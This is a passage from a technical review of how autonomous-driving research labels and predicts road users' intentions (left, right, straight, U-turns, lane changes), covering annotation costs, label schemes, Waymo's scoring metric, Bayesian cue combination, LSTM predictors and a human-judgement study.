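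But this test assumes that TAP's labels are correct. Any trajectory TAP retrieves has matching labels by definition, so TAP could not fail it. The test does show that two paths can be close together and still differ in steering or speed. Waymo's dataset has no action labels to compare with, so it is unknown how often TAP's "left turn" matches a person's judgement.

### What human annotators add

TAP labels 1,000 trajectories in 3.8 seconds, so all 25,889 take about 100 seconds. Labelling them by hand at ten seconds each would take 72 hours of work, and more if a second person checked the labels.

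Labelling by hand takes time, which limits how much data people can label. LOKI, which annotators labelled frame by frame, contains a little over two hours of recordings. INT2, a dataset of traffic at junctions, contains up to 10,200 hours. Watching all of it once would take one person about five years of full-time work. Its developers used software to extract the trajectories and had people check the quality.

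Changing a definition also takes more work with hand-made labels. Gadzhiev and Morochko could try three sets of angles by rerunning their program, whereas annotators would have to look again at every path near the boundary. Finer schemes, such as Waymo's eight path types, add more boundaries for annotators to disagree about.

Annotators can use information that is missing from the coordinates, such as a driver's indicator or the direction a pedestrian is looking. This lets them distinguish people waiting to cross from people who have merely stopped, as LOKI's labels do. Annotators can also label the irregular paths that INTENT's rule leaves out.

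The extra information may improve the forecasts only slightly, as it did with LOKI. A well-tested rule is probably better for simple left and right turns, where the path contains most of the evidence. Hand annotation is more useful for people who are standing still, since their positions provide so little evidence.

Researchers can also write a rule and check a sample of its labels by hand, as Gadzhiev and Morochko did. They found no errors among 100 paths labelled straight, but that result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%, which would mean 685 mistakes among all 18,518 paths labelled straight, equal to a fifth of the number of turns. Even a small check catches serious faults, though. INTENT's rule, as printed, finds so few left turns that anyone trying to plot 100 of them would have struggled to find enough.

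## Why so few classes, and which movements they miss

INTENT's four classes do not cover U-turns, lane changes or cars backing out of driveways. Tang and Ma could have added a class for each. Several arguments support keeping the list short, but there is a serious objection to each.

### Arguments for a short list

A network needs many examples of a class to learn it, and recordings contain few unusual movements. In 1,000 recordings with the mix that Gadzhiev and Morochko found in Argoverse 2, about 130 would be turns. Splitting them into left and right leaves roughly 65 each, and splitting those into gradual, medium and sharp leaves about 22 per class.

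Collecting more data makes finer classes practical, though the rarest ones stay hard to learn. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor called MTR on 32,000 vehicle paths from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and then on two million paths from three datasets combined. The larger training set cut MTR's error on nuScenes' right-hand U-turns by almost two thirds. But when they trained MTR on 1.8 million paths from Waymo's dataset, its error on right-hand U-turns was still twice its error on right turns.

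Coarse labels also take little work to produce, because software can compute them from coordinates. Labeling by hand can take very long. *EMT* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of dash-camera videos from the United Arab Emirates with eleven intention labels. Professional annotators spent about 70 hours on each of its 20 videos, or 1,400 hours for 57 minutes of film. Much of that time must have gone into drawing and tracking boxes around road users, so the intention labels alone took less. Software can also compute finer labels, as when Feng and colleagues sorted the paths in their three datasets into eight types. Labels save annotators' time if they depend only on positions, however many there are, but a label such as "waiting to cross" still needs a person.

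Tang and Ma also argue that knowing the intention leaves the predictor fewer possible futures to search. A car travelling at 10 m/s could be almost anywhere within 40 m after four seconds, and the class "left" rules out most of that area. But the class does not specify speed, and two drivers who turn left at 3 m/s and 6 m/s are 12 m apart after four seconds.

Some evidence suggests that predictors sort movements this way without being trained to. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that forecast paths without named classes. They chose the same four directions as INTENT and trained simple classifiers to identify them from the networks' internal states. For one network, on Waymo's data, the classifier was correct about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems if most of the road users were going straight, because a classifier that always predicted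 "straight" would also do well.

A person can check a short list of classes against a video. Tang and Ma plotted INTENT's output for one of the pedestrian scenes and found that paths bent further left as the probability of "left" rose. But a readable label can omit what matters most. Feng and colleagues point out that their eight types count a car that is speeding up and a car that is slowing down both as "straight", and INTENT's four do the same. A second label for speed can help, and two short labels are still easy to read. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) labels steering and acceleration separately. At up to 60 km/h, it ignores average accelerations below 0.6 m/s² and treats those above 2.5 m/s² as strong.

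Finally, the classes correspond to some conflicts over right of way. Suppose a self-driving car is going straight through a junction in a country that drives on the right. An oncoming car that turns left will cross its path, while one that goes straight or turns right will not. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) lists unprotected turns, where no signal holds back oncoming traffic, among the critical situations for prediction. It also lists merges and lane changes, which can cause a conflict even when both drivers are going "straight".

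For pedestrians the correspondence is weaker. If two people are walking in the same direction on opposite sides of a street, a left turn takes one into the road and the other into a shop, so the class is useful to a planner only with a map.

### Movements without a class of their own

A U-turn to the left begins like an ordinary left turn, so a predictor that receives only positions cannot distinguish them at first. If it outputs "left" for a U-turn, the steering direction is correct, but the planner may treat the car as entering a side street when it is about to come back along the same road.

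A lane change moves a car about 3.5 m sideways but leaves it pointing in its original direction, so Gadzhiev and Morochko's angle rule would label a completed lane change "straight". The rule in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* measures how far the car ends up from the line it had been following. Its two thresholds are 0.5 m and 1.5 m at speeds up to 60 km/h, and 0.2 m and 0.6 m at higher speeds. A full lane change exceeds all of them, so this rule groups it with the turns.

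Measuring both sideways movement and final angle solves the problem. *ACT-Bench* (2024), a test of AI models that simulate driving, has separate classes for shifting left and shifting right. A path belongs to one of these classes if its sideways movement is large and its final angle is small.

Reversing poses a different problem, because a list of positions does not record which end of a car is the front. A car backing straight out of a drive produces the same row of points as a car driving forwards along the same path. INTENT assumes that cars travel forwards, so it would label both "straight". The difference matters to the planner because a driver who has backed into the road will usually stop and pull away in another direction.

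Taş and Wagner's speed classes include "backwards", which covered 24% of the movements in Argoverse 2 and 4% in Waymo's dataset. The Argoverse 2 figure is too high to be all real reversing, and most of it is probably parked cars whose recorded positions drifted slightly backwards. The same fault led Gadzhiev and Morochko to rewrite their own rule.

A car creeping forward at a stop line falls between "static" and "straight". Under Gadzhiev and Morochko's rule, its label depends on how far it travels in six seconds. At 0.1 m/s it covers 0.6 m and is labelled stationary, at 0.3 m/s it covers 1.8 m and is undefined, and at 0.4 m/s it covers 2.4 m and is labelled as going straight. At all three speeds, the driver may be edging out to see past a parked van. INTENT's threshold for static is so low that none of the three would count as static.

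### Left relative to what

A left turn can only be defined relative to a forward direction. Suppose a car is driving north at 10 m/s and follows its lane round a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 m. In five seconds it travels 50 m and its heading changes by 57 degrees. A self-driving car is waiting in a side road beyond the bend, facing south.

| Forward direction | How the other car moves | Class |
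|---|---|---|
| The other car's heading at the start | 42 m forward and 23 m to the left | Left |
| Along the lane | 50 m forward, with no sideways movement | Straight |
| The way the self-driving car is facing | 42 m nearer and 23 m to the right | Right |

Each of the three classes is correct in its own frame of reference. The lane is the most useful frame on a bend, because it separates drivers who are following the road from drivers who are leaving it. But it requires a map and works badly at junctions. A driver in a left-turn lane can stay within its markings all the way round the corner, so "keeping lane" does not show which road the car will take.

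Even rules that use the road user's own heading can give different results. Gadzhiev and Morochko use the heading at the last observed moment, while Tang and Ma rotate the path so that forward is the line from the first observed position to the last. For a car that has turned steadily through 40 degrees while observed, the two directions differ by 20 degrees. Someone standing still has no direction of travel, so left and right are undefined until the person moves or the software estimates which way they are facing.

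Some datasets mix frames of reference. Waymo lists ROAD-Waymo, an extension of its data by Oxford Brookes University, with action labels that include "turning-right" and "moving-away". The first presumably describes the road user's own turn, while the second describes movement relative to the car that made the recording.

At a roundabout, a vehicle's label depends on how the classes are defined. Where traffic drives on the right, a driver going straight on steers right to enter, left around the island and right again to leave, with no overall change of direction. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, a car at 8 m/s turns left by 23 degrees every second, so a heading-based rule would label circulating cars "left" and leaving cars "right". EMT's annotators instead follow the lanes, labelling a circulating vehicle "lane-keeping" and one that is leaving "merge-right". Either scheme can separate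 the drivers who leave from those who stay on, the distinction that matters for a car waiting to enter. But if a single label covers the whole trip, the turns cancel and the path may count as "straight".

For pedestrians, whether a path leads to the kerb matters more than whether it turns. Suppose someone is walking along the pavement at 1.4 m/s, 1 m from the kerb, and veers 14 degrees towards the road. Gadzhiev and Morochko would label this path "straight", because their limit is 15 degrees, yet the person is approaching the kerb at 0.34 m/s and will reach it in about three seconds. If the person has been walking at that angle all along, the heading does not change at all. INTENT can divide its probabilities between going straight and turning, but that would not help here, because the danger is that the straight path leads into the road.

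### Finer schemes

| Scheme | Classes | Additions to INTENT's four |
|---|---|---|
| Taş and Wagner | Stationary, straight, left, right; separate labels for speed (high, moderate, low, backwards) and acceleration (accelerating, decelerating, constant) | Reversing and changes of speed |
| Waymo's path types | Stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn, right U-turn | U-turns and a middle group between straight and turning |
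| EMT, vehicles | Lane-keeping, merge-left, merge-right, turn-left, turn-right, braking, stopped, reversing | Lane changes, braking and reversing |
| EMT, pedestrians | Walking, waiting to cross, crossing, stopped | The person's relation to the road, but no left or right |

Ettinger and colleagues name Waymo's eight types in their paper but don't give the angles or distances that separate them. These types describe the shape of a path, while EMT's labels, much like LOKI's, also describe the path's purpose. EMT's "merge-right" label covers changing lanes, joining another stream of traffic and leaving a main road.

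None of these schemes has labels specific to cyclists, and EMT contains only 14 cyclists. Abdel Madjid and colleagues mention a Chinese dataset, BLVD, that has seven labels shared by cyclists and motorcyclists. A cyclist at a red light can stand still for a minute and then cross the junction within seconds, so separate labels for waiting and starting would be more informative than "static".

To find out how well software can predict the eleven EMT labels, Abdel Madjid and colleagues trained a small network to forecast each road user's label over the next second. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The results depended heavily on how much of the trajectory the network received:

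| Label | F1 with 1 s observed | F1 with 2 s observed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 90% | 97% |
| Stopped | 69% | 91% |
| Turn-left | 17% | 77% |
| Merge-right | 12% | 76% |
| Reversing | 5% | 76% |
| Braking | 2% | 35% |
| Average of all eleven | 30% | 79% |

Such a large gain from one extra second deserves caution. The test samples are short, overlapping pieces of longer recordings, and the paper does not explain whether pieces of the same vehicle's path could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the network may have memorized some of the answers.

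Braking remained difficult to predict even with two seconds of history. Abdel Madjid and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of examples. Another likely reason is that the annotators could see brake lights, whereas the network received only movements within the image. A finer label is useful only if the network receives the information needed to recognize it. The network also had no information about the type of road user, and sometimes labelled a pedestrian crossing the road as a vehicle keeping its lane.

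### Why Waymo averages its score over path types

When most road users go straight, a predictor can score well by always forecasting "straight". In this invented example, predictor A does this, while predictor B also forecasts turns and makes some mistakes.

| True type | Road users | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 80 | 80 (100%) | 64 (80%) |
| Left | 10 | 0 (0%) | 7 (70%) |
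| Right | 8 | 0 (0%) | 6 (75%) |
| U-turn | 2 | 0 (0%) | 1 (50%) |
| Share of all road users | 100 | 80% | 78% |
| Average of the four types | | 25% | 69% |

A scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, but a self-driving car that relied on it would drive into the path of every oncoming vehicle that turned left. Averaging over the types gives the 20 road users who turn three quarters of the weight, and B then scores much higher.

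Waymo's score, called mean average precision, applies this idea to predicted paths. For a forecast eight seconds ahead, a path counts as a hit if it ends within 3 m sideways and 6 m lengthways of the true position. These limits are half as large for slow road users. The scoring software ranks the predicted paths by confidence. Working down the list, it tracks the share of paths that are hits and the share of road users with a hit so far, and combines the two into an average precision. Only one path per road user can count as a hit, so a confident wrong path lowers the score. The software does this separately for each of the eight path types and averages the results.

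Ettinger and colleagues tested a simple predictor that assumes every road user keeps its current velocity. It scored 0.02 out of 1 for vehicles, compared with 0.23 for a network that also used the map, the traffic lights and the movements of others. The network made six guesses per vehicle and the simple predictor made one, so part of the gap comes from the extra guesses. As the network made more guesses, its smallest displacement error kept falling, but its mean average precision peaked at three guesses for forecasts of three and five seconds, and at six guesses for eight seconds.

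Equal weights make the average depend heavily on a few rare cases, so a developer could move up a ranking through luck. In the example, one more or one fewer correct U-turn changes the average by 12.5 percentage points, while one straight path changes it by 0.3. The weights also don't depend on danger, so a U-turn on an empty street counts as much as all the left turns across oncoming traffic combined.

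### How common each type is

Feng and colleagues sorted the vehicle paths in Waymo's dataset, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes into Waymo's eight types. Straight paths made up 54% to 68% of the paths in each dataset, and U-turns were very rare. Left and right turns made up about twice the share in Waymo's dataset that they did in the other two. To build Waymo's dataset, Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger collection for scenes with turns, merges and other interactions, and when choosing whose path to predict they favoured road users who did not go straight at a constant speed. The larger share of turns therefore doesn't show that drivers turn more often where Waymo's cars operate, and a predictor trained on the dataset may predict turns more often than they happen on the road.

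The share of stationary road users varies even more, because it depends on which road users the researchers count. For Argoverse 2, Gadzhiev and Morochko reported 1.8%, while Taş and Wagner reported 51%. Taş and Wagner also reported 28% for Waymo's dataset. Gadzhiev and Morochko counted only the one road user per recording selected for prediction, while Taş and Wagner probably counted the surrounding traffic too, including parked cars. Different thresholds could not plausibly explain the gap between 1.8% and 51%. EMT's developers keep parked vehicles in their data for tracking but remove them for trajectory prediction. A reported accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how many parked cars were in the test.

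### How errors differ by type

Feng and colleagues measured the distance from the true final position to the nearest of six predicted ones, and added a penalty of up to 1 if the predictor had given that path a low probability. Lower scores are better. These are the results for MTR:

| Path type | Trained and tested on nuScenes | Trained on all three, tested on nuScenes | Trained and tested on Waymo's dataset |
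|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | 1.09 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.13 |
| Straight-left | 4.26 | 3.06 | 2.90 |
| Straight-right | 4.85 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| Left | 4.85 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Right | 4.82 | 3.53 | 2.83 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | 4.58 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | 5.96 |
| All paths | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.12 |

With training on nuScenes alone, the overall score of 2.86 is close to the score for straight paths, so a developer who checked only the overall score would miss that the error on turns was nearly twice as large. The combined training data improved predictions for every type except stationary vehicles, and improved them far more for turns than for straight paths. The U-turn figures are the least reliable because the test data contain so few U-turns.

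The breakdown can also change which predictor looks better. On Waymo's dataset, MTR had a lower overall error than a smaller network called AutoBot (2.12 against 2.47), but AutoBot did better on straight-left, straight-right and left U-turn paths. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) had earlier divided Waymo's paths into straight and non-straight, and found limitations in three predictors that the usual overall scores did not show.

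A more recent comparison shows that simple predictors still do worse on turns. Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their network and a constant-velocity predictor one position per second and no map. The constant-velocity predictor had an average displacement error of 8.5 m on turns and 5.1 m over all paths. The network's errors were about 6.7 m on turns and 3.8 m over all paths.

The network's error was 24% to 30% lower than that of the better simple method on both straight paths and turns, at every rate they tested from one to ten positions a second. They had expected the network to lose its advantage on straight paths when positions were this sparse, because extending a straight line seems easy. A likely reason it did not is that drivers who go straight still brake and accelerate, which a constant-velocity forecast misses. For pedestrians, however, constant velocity was more accurate than the network.

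Feng and colleagues therefore also sorted paths by how far a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's motion ended from its actual final position. The path of a car that brakes hard for a red light counts as difficult on this measure, although it is straight. The error was less than 10 m for about 24% of the paths in Waymo's dataset, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, adding the other two datasets to the training data reduced MTR's score from 4.52 to 2.97 for paths with an error between 30 and 50 m, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 for those between 50 and 100 m.

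## Recognising a coming turn

A driver who is going to turn right usually brakes several seconds before steering. A predictor can use this braking and other early cues to raise its estimated probability of a turn while the car is still going straight. Most early cues also have other explanations, so the predictor has to combine them.

### Cues in the trajectory

Speed usually gives the earliest warning, because a car has to slow down to turn. But drivers also slow down for red lights. Klingelschmitt, Platho and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Behavior and Situation Information for Reliably Estimating Multiple Intentions*, recorded 37 approaches to seven junctions with traffic lights. At 15 to 20 m before the stop line, the speeds of drivers who turned right overlapped with those of drivers who went straight and drivers who stopped.

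They got a clearer cue by calculating how fast the car would be going at the stop line if it kept braking at the same rate. For a car with speed v, acceleration a (negative when braking) and distance d to the line, the square of that speed is v² + 2ad. In this invented example, three cars are 18 m from the line and all are travelling at 8 m/s:

| Acceleration | v² + 2ad | At the stop line | Likely explanation |
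|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 m/s | Going straight |
| −1.3 m/s² | 17.2 | 4.1 m/s | Turning |
| −2 m/s² | −8 | Stops 2 m before the line | Stopping for the light |

Klingelschmitt and colleagues compared two simple classifiers at two seconds before the line. One used distance and this new quantity, and the other used distance, speed and acceleration. The first was better at telling right turns from straight crossings, probably because classifiers of this type add up their inputs and cannot multiply acceleration by distance. The comparison covered only 20 approaches.

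A change of heading is stronger evidence of a turn, but it comes later. Klingelschmitt and colleagues left out the rate of turning because it changes noticeably only just before and during the turn. A small change of heading can also be in the opposite direction to the turn. Oczko, Başaran and Dressler (2025) note in *Explainable LSTM-Based Cyclist Intention Prediction at Intersections* that cyclists naturally drift a little to the left before turning right.

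Drivers may also move towards one side of the lane before a turn. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the predictor needs accurate positions to detect this shift.

The most useful cue depends on the road layout. In *Classification of Driver Intentions at Roundabouts*, Sackmann, Bey and colleagues (2020) tried to predict whether drivers would leave at the next exit. Including speed and acceleration made their classifier worse, because drivers who leave a roundabout travel at similar speeds to those who stay. Heading and curvature (how sharply the path bends) worked best. About 10 m before the exit, the two groups' paths differed visibly in curvature, while their positions still overlapped.

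### Cues outside the trajectory

An indicator is the most direct sign of a turn, but some drivers forget to use it and others leave it on by mistake. Lane markings can give a much earlier warning. A driver in a lane marked for left turns only will nearly always turn left, so a predictor with a lane map can predict the turn 100 m from the junction, before the driver has begun to brake.

The map also shows which turns are possible. If the only side road is on the right, the predictor can rule out a left turn into a side road. *Open-set Intersection Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a junction with two exits on the left, where the class "left" does not specify which road the driver will take.

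Other traffic can produce the same cues as a coming turn. A driver who brakes behind a slow lorry, for example, may have no plan to turn. Klingelschmitt and colleagues therefore gave their system the distance and relative speed of the car in front, as well as the colour of the traffic light, and added a separate class for drivers following another car. For lane changes, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* takes account of up to eight surrounding vehicles.

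Some cues are available only inside the turning car, so a self-driving car cannot use them to predict what the cars around it will do. *Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals* (2025) describes an earlier system that used the car's own steering-wheel angle and accelerator pedal to distinguish left turns, right turns and going straight. Even with these signals, the system was right in only 74.5% of cases three seconds before the manoeuvre, rising to 93.5% at two seconds and 94.2% at one second. At 10 m/s, the car would be 30, 20 and 10 m from the manoeuvre at those times.

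### Combining cues with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives a way to update the class probabilities when a new cue appears. The predictor starts with a prior, the probability of each class before the cue. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that cue if the class is correct. It then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

P(class | cue) = P(cue | class) × P(class) / total over all classes

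As an illustration, suppose 70% of drivers go straight at a junction, 15% turn left and 15% turn right. A car brakes early, and a moment later its heading shifts slightly left.

| | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of early braking | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| **Probability after braking** | **0.26** | **0.34** | **0.40** |
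| Likelihood of a small shift to the left | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Previous probability × likelihood | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.020 |
| **Probability after both cues** | **0.08** | **0.80** | **0.12** |

The first three products add up to 0.265, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities after braking. Braking makes a turn likely but gives little indication of whether it will be left or right. Most of the evidence for the direction then comes from the change of heading.

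The result after each cue becomes the prior for the next, so the predictor can keep updating its estimate as the car approaches. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* uses this method and defines the probability of "left" as the chance that a left lane change will occur within a fixed number of frames, given everything observed so far.

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if each cue is new evidence. Software that measures ten times a second gets ten readings from one second of braking, all of the same press of the pedal. Treating them as ten separate cues would raise the probability of "right" in the example from 40% to 82% and reduce "straight" almost to zero, although the driver had done nothing new. Sackmann and colleagues avoid this by using only the measurements at the car's current position, but this gives a single noisy measurement more influence.

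A likelihood of zero causes a different error. If the software assumed that nobody going straight ever indicates left, one indicator left on by mistake would reduce the probability of "straight" to zero. No later evidence could raise it, because zero times any number is zero.

Sackmann and colleagues obtained their likelihoods by measuring the average heading and curvature of leaving and staying cars at every metre of the roundabout, and how widely individual cars varied around each average. Their first version was overconfident and in the worst case gave the correct class a probability of only 3%. Adjusting the assumed variation to improve the classifier's score raised this worst-case probability to 42%, but the classifier reached certainty roughly 5 m later, which at 30 km/h is 0.6 seconds less warning.

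### Learning from sequences

A person has to choose the cues and the form of the likelihoods for a classifier like this one. A recurrent neural network instead learns from labelled recordings. It reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that carries information forward. At each step it combines the new measurements xₜ with the hidden state from the previous step:

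hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W, U and b are numbers that training adjusts, and tanh is a function that keeps the results between −1 and 1. A final layer turns the hidden state into a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

In training, the software calculates a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. If the car turned left and the network gave "left" a probability of 0.34, the loss is 1.08, whereas a probability of 0.80 would give a loss of 0.22. The software repeatedly adjusts W, U, b and the final layer to reduce the average loss over all the recordings.

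If 34 of every 100 training cars with the same history turned left, the network gets the lowest average loss on them by giving "left" a probability of 0.34. With enough data, it can therefore learn the same probabilities that Bayes' theorem would give with accurate likelihoods, without counting ten readings of one braking movement as ten separate cues. It also learns the priors of its training data, which may be wrong for another junction.

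Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning from events many steps back. If the influence of a measurement halves at every step, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps, which is one second at ten measurements a second. Khosroshahi, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2016), in *Surround Vehicles Trajectory Analysis with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM) to avoid this. An LSTM stores information in memory cells. At each step, a forget gate sets how much of the old content to keep, an input gate sets how much new content to add, and an output gate sets how much to pass on. The content of a cell changes as follows, where f and i are the forget and input gates and g is the new content:

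cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

With a forget gate of 0.99, a cell retains 82% of its old content after 20 steps. In principle, it could keep a record of a driver's braking until the heading changes two seconds later, although cells in a trained network rarely have such clear roles.

A network's memory cannot make up for missing data. Khosroshahi and colleagues had only 51 vehicle paths from the KITTI recordings. In one test, their network recognised all three left turns and all six straight paths, but only one of four right turns. Right turns are short, and some recordings began when the car was already partway round the corner.

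Studies differ on how much memory improves predictions. Oczko and colleagues compared an LSTM with simple recurrent networks for predicting cyclists' turns. The LSTM gave left turns an average probability of 90% at 28 m from the centre of the junction, while the simple networks reached 85% only at 10 to 12 m. But Li and colleagues found that a network using only data from the current moment chose the correct exit 93.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for their full network with memory. Their networks received the car's position and heading relative to each possible exit, so data from a single moment already included much of the information needed to predict the exit.

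### How early predictors recognise turns

In 2017, Phillips, Wheeler and Kochenderfer published an early network that used an LSTM to predict whether drivers would turn left, turn right or go straight. According to *Human Driver Behavior Prediction based on UrbanFlow* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the network was right more than 85% of the time on average, and its accuracy was consistent from as far as 150 m before the junction.

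Few drivers brake for a turn 150 m away, so much of this accuracy probably came from information other than braking. Phillips's published code, *IntentionPrediction*, uses recordings from two US streets and includes a function that looks up each vehicle's lane. The accuracy also depends on the share of drivers who went straight.

Most other studies report results from much closer to the junction. *Turn Prediction At Generalized Intersections* (2015) used lane maps and 375 recorded turns at various junctions. *INTENT: An LSTM Framework for Vehicle Intention Prediction in Intersection Scenarios* (Zaki and Elias, 2026) used drone recordings from Germany. Its network has the same name as Tang and Ma's but is a different model. In the table, ≈ marks values converted between distance and time, assuming a speed of 10 m/s.

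| Study | Road users | Distance | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Drivers, two US streets | Up to 150 m | ≈ 15 s | Over 85% correct |
| Klingelschmitt and colleagues | Two drivers, seven junctions | ≈ 30 m | 3 s | Over 80% correct |
| Klingelschmitt and colleagues | The same | ≈ 15 m | 1.5 s | 91.9% correct |
| *Turn Prediction At Generalized Intersections* | Drivers, varied junctions | ≈ 16 m | 1.6 s | Over 90% correct |
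| Zaki and Elias | Drivers, German junctions | ≈ 20 m | 2 s | 99.71% correct |
| Oczko and colleagues, left turns | Cyclists, one Berlin junction | 28 m | 5.0 s for the fastest | Average probability 90% |
| Oczko and colleagues, right turns | The same | 45 m | 6.0 s for the fastest | Average probability 92% |
| Oczko and colleagues, going straight | The same | 45 m | 4.5 s for the fastest | Average probability 97% |
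| Sackmann and colleagues | Drivers leaving or staying on a roundabout | About 5 m | ≈ 0.5 s | Correct class reaches 95% probability |

The percentages use different measures. "Correct" means that the most probable class was the right one, while Oczko and colleagues report the average probability that their network gave to the right class. At 28 m, the network's most probable class was wrong for 5 of 204 test rides, so it was 97.5% correct by the first measure. But three of those errors were left turns, so it missed 18% of the 17 left turns in the test. Two of the three cyclists it missed showed no sign of turning before they reached the centre of the junction.

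The cyclists' times also need care, because they run to the centre of the junction and assume that each rider keeps an average speed. Oczko and colleagues give 4.19 seconds for the fastest rider going straight, but 45 m at that rider's speed of 10.08 m/s takes 4.46 seconds. Their measurements came from the cyclists' own phones, which recorded orientation as well as position. A car's sensors would measure a cyclist's position more accurately than the phones' GPS, whose estimated error averaged about 7 m, but the car would not have the phone's orientation data.

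Klingelschmitt and colleagues' system was correct in 34 of 37 cases (91.9%). It recognised 13 of 14 right turns, but only two of the four cases where the driver was following another car. The data included no left turns.

Roundabouts leave the least warning. *A Recurrent Neural Network Solution for Predicting Driver Intention at Unsignalized Intersections* (Zyner, Worrall and Nebot, 2018) reports a warning of 1.3 seconds before any potential conflict at a roundabout, during which a car at 10 m/s travels about 13 m. This helps a self-driving car waiting to enter, which can start moving a little sooner. But a car already approaching at 10 m/s needs three seconds to stop gently, as in the earlier braking example.

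### Unfamiliar junctions

Predictors often do worse at junctions that were not in their training data. Oczko and colleagues tested their network on 127 rides through a second Berlin junction, also with four roads but at different angles:

- For left turns, the average probability of the correct class was 90% at 45 m. At the speed of the fastest left-turning cyclist at the first junction, that is 8 seconds before the centre.
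- For going straight, it reached 90% only at 20 m, or about 2 seconds for the fastest rider, compared with 45 m at the first junction.
- For right turns, it stayed too low to be useful.

The result for left turns is only weak evidence that the network could recognise them. The average probability it gave to a left turn fell from 90% to 80% as the cyclists got closer, when it should have risen. The network also failed to recognise right turns, so it may have been biased towards predicting "left" at this junction.

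Oczko and colleagues suggest that the different road angles caused the trouble. The network relied heavily on the cyclists' positions, given as latitude and longitude relative to the centre of the junction. It could therefore have learned that cyclists at a particular spot north or east of the centre usually turn right, which may be false where the roads run in other directions. Retraining on just 20 rides from the new junction improved the predictions considerably.

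Li and colleagues measured movement relative to the roads instead. Their software calculates the car's distance from, and heading relative to, each possible exit and each lane through the junction. The network scores every exit with the same calculation and turns the scores into probabilities, so it can handle any number of exits at any angle.

The method was trained on simulated drives through 77 junctions in Shanghai, then tested on 6,346 real trajectories from 98 junctions. It chose the correct exit 95.9% of the time overall and 95.1% of the time at the 47 junctions absent from the training data, which shows that it works at new junctions. However, these figures count every moment of each trajectory, including when the car had almost reached its exit, so they don't measure how many metres or seconds of warning the method gives. In addition, about 80% of the trajectories were straight.

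Sackmann and colleagues used a map to calculate one smooth path for leaving the roundabout and another for staying on it, then compared each car with the two. The correct class reached 95% probability about 7 m before the exit (0.7 seconds at 10 m/s), slightly earlier than with paths learned from recordings. At a second roundabout, it reached that level 1.5 m later than with the learned paths. The calculated paths cut corners more closely than real drivers do, so for part of the approach the classifier was biased towards "staying", even for cars that were about to leave. The researchers also still needed some recordings to tune the paths and the allowance for variation.

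### How people judge the same cues

In *Human predictions of another vehicle at an intersection*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sluimer (2025) tested which cues people use to predict what another car will do. Thirty drivers with an average age of 32 watched short simulated scenes on a laptop. The scenes showed the view from inside a car approaching a crossroads at 5 m/s, while another car approached at 10 m/s and always got there first.

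After about five seconds, the scene froze and the cars disappeared. The participant then divided 100% among forward, left and right by moving a dot inside a triangle with one direction at each corner. The dot started in the middle, at 33.3% for each direction. Someone who expected a left turn but was not sure might choose 90% left and 10% forward.

Sluimer varied five things across 168 scenes:

- **Position:** the other car was ahead of the participant, coming the opposite way, or approaching from the left or right.
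- **Heading:** at the freeze, it pointed straight ahead, or 5 or 10 degrees to either side.
- **Indicators:** they were on or off, and when on they always matched the heading.
- **Braking:** the car kept its speed, braked early and gently to 4.5 m/s, or braked late and hard to 5.5 m/s.
- **Lane position:** it drove 0.2 m to the left or right of the lane's centre.

The first participant tested an earlier way of answering, so Sluimer left out that person's results. The analysis used 4,948 answers.

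Heading had the strongest effect. The table shows the range that contained the middle half of the answers:

| Heading at the freeze | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to the left | 58–99% | 0–34% | 0–6% |
| 5° to the left | 36–96% | 3–44% | 0–10% |
| Straight ahead | 8–30% | 46–83% | 6–25% |
| 5° to the right | 0–10% | 3–38% | 38–95% |
| 10° to the right | 0–4% | 0–21% | 73–100% |

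At 5 degrees, people disagreed widely about how likely the turn was. Sluimer points out that such a small angle could come from normal wobble or from a driver making room to turn the other way.

The other car's position mattered almost as much. Most answers favoured a turn when the car was ahead or coming the opposite way, and going forward when it came from the left or right, although only about one scene in nine showed a car pointing straight ahead. People were also less confident about cars from the side, and took about half a second longer to answer than the typical 3.9 seconds or so for a car ahead.

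Participants probably missed some of the cues on cars coming from the side. A car from the right that is about to turn right signals on its far side, and the frame of the participant's own car partly hid cars from the left. Priority rules may also have confused participants, because in much of Europe a driver coming from the left has to give way, and the simulated cars did not always do so.

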